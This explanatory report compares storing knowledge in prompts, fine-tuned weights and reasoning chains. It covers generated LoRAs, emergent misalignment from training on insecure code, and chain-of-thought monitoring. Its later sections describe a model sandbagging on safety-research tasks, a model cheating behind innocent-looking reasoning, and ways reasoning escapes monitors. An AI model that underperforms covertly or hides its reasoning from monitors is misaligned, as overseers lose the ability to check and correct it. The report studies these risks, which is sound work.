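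The method can store text that is too long for the target model to read at once, because it splits the text into pieces and joins the LoRAs made from them. In a test of finding a number hidden in filler text, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 40,000 tokens, five times the model's context window. Finding a number is much easier than understanding an argument of that length.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a network that generates the LoRA for all layers jointly. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, generated LoRAs for a model with 284 billion weights. With these LoRAs, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly on new documents, compared with 63.4% without them, but it was given the correct earlier tokens each time. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found that generated LoRAs for different documents resemble one another, while trained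 LoRAs are nearly unrelated to one another. Weight changes that serve the same purpose can have very different structures, as with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Letting the model choose its layers

A system that stores one document after another also has to avoid overwriting the earlier ones. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model with 28 layers reads each passage and lists up to ten layers to update. A program trains a LoRA on those layers and merges it into the model before the next passage. The researchers trained the model to choose layers better by rewarding correct answers about the new passage and penalising any loss on earlier ones.

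| Correct answers | Just after each passage | After all 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No passage and no training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Earlier self-editing method, applied in sequence | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| Chosen layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Chosen layers, with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Choosing which layers to update clearly helped the model learn new passages. But after it had read all 100, it answered fewer questions about the earlier passages than it could have without reading any of them. Always updating the last ten layers preserved nearly as much knowledge of those passages as choosing the layers did.

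The method did better when it stored one long document in pieces. It scored 42.3% on documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 38.0% for a model with the full text in context. The test used only 40 of these documents, with one question each, so the difference is fewer than two questions.

### When a lower loss is not a memory

Test-time training updates a model's weights while it is in use, on text it has just processed. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Perplexity* that most tests of this method cannot show whether a model will remember anything. In the 24 papers they reviewed, most of the evidence concerned lower loss on nearby text, rewards or the use of a long input. To show that an assistant remembers a customer's allergy, a test would have to check whether it brings up the allergy days later, in answer to a differently worded question.

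To show the difference, they gave three Qwen3 models invented access codes, made one LoRA update for each and then removed the text. The loss on the correct answers fell by 0.5 to 0.7, yet none of the models produced a correct code in 48 attempts. A fall of 0.7 only doubles a probability, so an answer that was very unlikely before the update is still very unlikely after it.

One update is a deliberately weak method, so the result does not show that storing facts in weights is impossible. A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall to 72.9%, but it also reduced the share of unrelated prompts that the model handled correctly from 97.9% to 9.7%. Testing only recall would not have revealed this drop.

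The criticism applies directly to Internalizer's accuracy figure, which measures how well the model predicts tokens when given the correct earlier ones. It applies less to Doc-to-LoRA and self-distillation, where researchers graded the models' written answers to questions. But even these tests mostly covered material the developers had just added, without days of other updates in between.

### A long calculation in one pass

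Developers can also try to move a chain into the weights by training a model to directly give the answers it first reached through long reasoning. For the five cups, the training data would contain each list of swaps and the ball's final position, without the reasoning in between.

The model might memorise the answers. Two of five cups can be swapped in ten ways, so there are 100 million lists of eight swaps but $10^{20}$ lists of twenty, which is far too many to store. The model might also learn to combine neighbouring swaps, but if theorists are right about the limits of a single pass, no training can make a fixed network handle lists of every length.

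Training on answers alone can also damage a model's existing reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions with expert answers but no reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. With self-distillation, where the teacher saw the expert answer but still reasoned in its own way, accuracy instead rose to 43.7% and responses stayed nearly as long as before training. Because the answers came from experts, not the model's own chains of reasoning, the experiment shows a risk of such training but doesn't measure how much reasoning a model can learn to do in one pass.

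In *Denser ≠ Better*, including the reasoning in what the student copies helped with tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, but hurt performance in mathematics and science. The researchers think long chains of reasoning contain many false starts and habits that have little to do with getting the right answer.

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that one forward pass can do more than it used to, but better pretraining may explain this just as well as distilled reasoning could.

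### From the weights back to a prompt

Facts are easy to move back into context if someone has kept the text. When Song and colleagues stored the access codes as searchable text, the smallest model answered all 48 questions on which the one-step update had failed. The search in that test was easy, however, and with misleading passages mixed in, it never ranked the right passage first.

Trained behaviour is harder to move into a prompt. The word "Alright" recovered only about a third of what Zhang and colleagues' model had gained from reward training, and putting past attacks in the prompt gave Fallah and colleagues' model none of the resistance it gained from self-distillation. A carefully chosen prompt might have recovered more in both cases, but the best prompt can be very hard to find. In the example of the two coins, no prompt could do what fine-tuning did.

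For this reason, it makes sense to keep the text as the original and treat the weights as a copy. *vSFT* (2026) describes this as an advantage of generated LoRAs, because developers can store and edit a change in ordinary language and generate the weights only when they need them.

### Kind, timescale or cost

The difference in timescale between training and prompting reflects how people have usually used them more than what they can do. Training is usually slow and its effects last, while a prompt works at once and its effects soon end. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their attention layers in these terms, with slow training producing a network that then learns quickly from examples. But Doc-to-LoRA changes weights in a fifth of a second, and a shop can leave the same system prompt in place for years.

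Memory use explains more of the choice between context and weights. In the hidden-number test, answering with a 128,000-token text in context took more than 12 GB of extra memory, compared with less than 50 MB for a LoRA. But the LoRA takes time to make and is somewhat less accurate. A company may find that trade worthwhile when it has many questions about one document.

With many documents, keeping them as files and training the model on them begin to look different in kind. Adding a file to a folder doesn't change the other files, but successive weight updates change the same numbers. Separate LoRAs avoid this, but then something has to choose the right one for each question, as a search program chooses a document.

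Chaining has the strongest case for being different in kind from the other two routes. A prompt and a weight change can both supply the returns policy, and a developer can convert one into the other with modest losses. Neither adds layers to the network, so a model that must follow an ever longer list of swaps will eventually need to write out intermediate steps.

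## What lasts, what spreads and what can be undone

Suppose the shop's assistant starts accepting returns it should refuse. If the cause is a line in its prompt, someone can find and delete it. If the cause is fine-tuning, nobody can read the mistake in the weights, and every customer gets the same wrong answers until the shop restores an earlier version. If the assistant made a mistake partway through a long chain, starting again may be enough, unless it has already paid the refunds.

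| | Context | Fine-tuning | Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the change lasts | Until the text leaves the context | Until someone replaces the weights | Until the run ends, apart from saved files and outside actions |
| Whom it affects | Users whose calls include the text | Everyone who uses those weights | The user who started the run, and anyone its actions affect |
| How far it spreads | Usually not beyond related tasks | Sometimes to unrelated subjects | To later steps and to helpers |
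| Can people read it? | Yes | Not directly | In part |
| Can people undo it? | Yes, by deleting the text | Yes, by restoring an old copy, but not one lesson at a time | Only if its actions are reversible |

### After the text is gone

Examples in the context can keep affecting a model's answers after they are no longer relevant. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, measured this with small transformers they had trained to work out a numerical rule from examples. Each example gave two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and an output. Under a linear rule the output might be $3a + b$, and under a quadratic one it might be proportional to $3a^2 + b^2$. The context contained up to 20 examples of a linear rule, followed by up to 20 of a new quadratic rule, and the model had to predict the next quadratic output.

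Without any linear examples, the model made almost no errors once it had seen more than two quadratic ones. Linear examples generally made its predictions worse. Further quadratic examples helped it recover, but each one helped less than the last. Models that had trained on linear rules first and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest, while those that had trained on both in random order recovered slowest. The models that recovered fastest did much worse when the examples switched from quadratic to linear, because they had partly forgotten linear rules.

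The networks' training never included a switch, so they had not learned that old examples can stop applying. A language model is trained on many texts that change subject, so it may cope better. But Rød and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment in which Vicuna-13B, an early chatbot, answered questions about short stories. It got every answer right with one story in its context and about 75% right with eight. Dropping the oldest stories improved its accuracy, but summarising the earlier ones did not.

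Deleting a passage ends its direct effect, but indirect effects can remain. If staff remove a wrong returns limit from a conversation but leave the twelve verdicts based on it, those verdicts are still examples of the wrong rule. Sinha and colleagues found that wrong answers in the history made more wrong answers likely, at least in models that did not reason before answering. The assistant may also have copied the limit into its notes, or the company may have trained a later model on the conversation.

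### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original model gave no such answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a follow-up, lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

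When the requests explained that the code was for a class on computer security, training on the same answers did not have this broad effect, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that gives people flawed code without telling them. This resembles the Bayesian account of prompts, in which examples raise the probability of whatever would best explain them, except that here the change is in the weights.

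In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why the lesson spreads. They taught a model to give bad advice on only one subject, but had to penalize changes to its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned the general version, which fitted the examples more efficiently and was more stable.

*Conditional misalignment* tested three common remedies: mixing the bad examples with a larger number of harmless ones, fine-tuning the model on harmless data afterwards, and adding instructions that account for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The treated models could behave well in ordinary tests, but the broad misbehaviour returned when the researchers added cues from the original training to the test questions. For a model that had trained on insecure code, such a cue might be a request to lay out an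 answer like a program. A company that discovers bad training data would therefore do better to return to the weights from before that training than to try to cancel out the bad examples with good ones.

### The same kind of examples in a prompt

Harmful examples can have a similar effect without training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, took reckless advice about money and extreme sports from other researchers' datasets for studying emergent misalignment. They put eight pieces of this advice in the context of Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked it 64 questions, most on other subjects. In some prompts the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, and in others as documents to consult.

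When the advice appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, the share of misaligned replies was 30 percentage points higher for finance and 32 points higher for sports than when the same advice appeared in documents. With documents, the share stayed below 1%. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model recommended cutting off the user's existing social support if it had read the earlier answers, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community if it had read the documents.

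The researchers then used only documents, with and without an instruction to continue in the documents' style. They also tried safe documents of the same length. The figures below come from 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime.

| Misaligned answers | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful documents and a request to continue in their style | 54.3% | 54.3% |
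| Safe documents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe documents and the same request | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The harmful text and the request each had almost no effect alone. Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction-following could explain this, since a model that follows instructions will give bad advice when asked to imitate bad advice. The 30-point difference in the first experiment is more surprising, because those prompts contained no explicit request.

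The effect appeared in Gemini and Grok, but the researchers did not find it in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Gemini, two to eight finance examples had the strongest effect, and longer contexts led to more refusals. In four tests, a system message that marked the passage as untrusted evidence cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero, though the researchers did not try attacks optimised to get around it.

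These rates are not directly comparable with the 20% for GPT-4o, because the models and some of the questions were different. But bad examples in one user's prompt affect only that user, and only while they remain there, whereas bad training affects everyone who uses the model. Text in a shared system prompt or a shared folder of notes also reaches every user, but the company can read it and take it out.

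### Taking one lesson out of the weights

A company that has kept a copy of its old weights can undo fine-tuning by going back to them. If the changes are stored in a separate LoRA, it only has to remove that small file. Removing one thing the model learned in fine-tuning while keeping the rest is much harder.

Suppose the shop trains its model every night and discovers after the thirtieth update that the data for the third was wrong. Restoring the copy from the second night would remove the bad update, but also the 27 good ones that followed. The shop could redo those updates from that copy, but this would take another 27 nights' worth of training. If it instead subtracted only the third update, the later 27 would remain, but they were computed with the third in place, and nobody could be sure how the resulting model would behave. If the shop had kept the information in a folder of notes,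 it could delete the wrong line and search for later notes that relied on it.

A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall the copies. Users can also train away its safeguards.

### What the written steps leave out

A chain leaves a record that people or a monitoring model can check for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading labs and institutes, called this opportunity promising but possibly fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that monitors catch more when they read the reasoning than when they see only a model's actions, and that longer chains usually reveal more.

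But the network also computes between one written token and the next, and the text need not match that computation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined solutions to school mathematics problems whose steps a program could check. Correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, although nothing in the experiment encouraged the models to hide anything. The models must have reached some of those answers by luck or by calculations they did not write down.

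A model's written steps are most informative when it needs them to complete the task. The same paper cites 2025 work in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required a chain of thought. As models become able to do more in one forward pass, fewer tasks require a chain of thought.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested frontier models before release. Many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent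 models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this is hard to sustain over very long chains.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects the first of these trends to pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps when their pretrained versions have lower perplexity. Perplexity is another way of expressing the average loss per token:

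$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average loss}}$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, so developers can't easily avoid the side effect without giving up better models. The study also found that reward training and training on model-written text can make it easier for a model to control the content of its reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

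Changes to the network's design can also hide more of its computation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before writing each token of reasoning. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' terms, this raises the number of operations a model can perform in sequence without any of them appearing in the text. Running through the layers four times before each token, for example, would roughly quadruple that number. Some experimental models write no intermediate text. Their "latent" chains of thought, examined in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), are vectors of numbers that feed back into the network.

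How developers train the chain also affects how much it reveals. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it went on cheating with innocent-looking reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) shows that training can also make reasoning more revealing. Its method encourages reasoning that carries information about the eventual output, without telling the model which behaviours a monitor will look for. In models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because of training that shortened it or pressure from a monitor, the method recovered much of the lost information. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models without this loss.

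Customers may not see a model's reasoning even when it is informative. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how people can govern models while they are in use, found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the full text, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. A company that relies on such a model has to either trust the developer to monitor the reasoning or judge the agent by its actions.

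### What a safety test covers

Changing a model's weights, context or scaffold can change its test results. In an example from Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work to improve AI capabilities. The model met about 16% of the hidden requirements when the tasks were described as capabilities work, but only 10% when they were described as safety research. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

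A tester who used only one description would have missed the problem. Reading the chain of thought would not reliably have exposed it either, because the reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed such behaviour. OpenAI has no evidence that the model was acting strategically. One of its researchers suggested that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly.

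Developers increasingly test more than the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company evaluates each model together with its safeguards, separately for research, internal use and public release. But customers then add their own prompts, documents and tools. Ten system prompts, five scaffolds and twenty small LoRAs make a thousand combinations, and nobody will test them all. The weights may also change. Liu and colleagues recorded the date of each run because a closed model's name may refer to different versions over time.

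A model that keeps learning makes this much worse. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, the researcher Stephanie Chan warned that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, static base model and do not suit models that keep changing. If the shop trains its assistant every night, the results of a week-long safety evaluation will be seven updates out of date when they arrive.

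The shop could run a short set of tests after every update and restore the previous night's copy if the new one fails. That would catch a sudden loss of ability or an obvious change in behaviour. It might miss misbehaviour that appears only with certain cues, as in *Conditional misalignment*, unless the tests happened to include those cues. New notes can also change an assistant's behaviour overnight, but the tester can read them and choose tests accordingly.

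### When a modification counts in law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained them. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if, as a rule of thumb, the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

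Very little fine-tuning comes near this threshold. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, a company would have to train it on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens to cross it. The shop's training run used 600,000 tokens, less than one five-millionth of that. Training on the 6,000 examples of insecure code would also fall far short, although it changed the model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to programming. The threshold saves small companies a good deal of paperwork, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

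A new prompt or scaffold involves no training, so it would not make a company the provider of the model under this test, however much it changed what the model could do. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, apply to the whole product. A change after release can count as a substantial modification under those rules if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and it affects the product's compliance or intended purpose. A new scaffold could meet that definition even if the weights stayed the same. For products that go on learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified before release and included in the first assessment.
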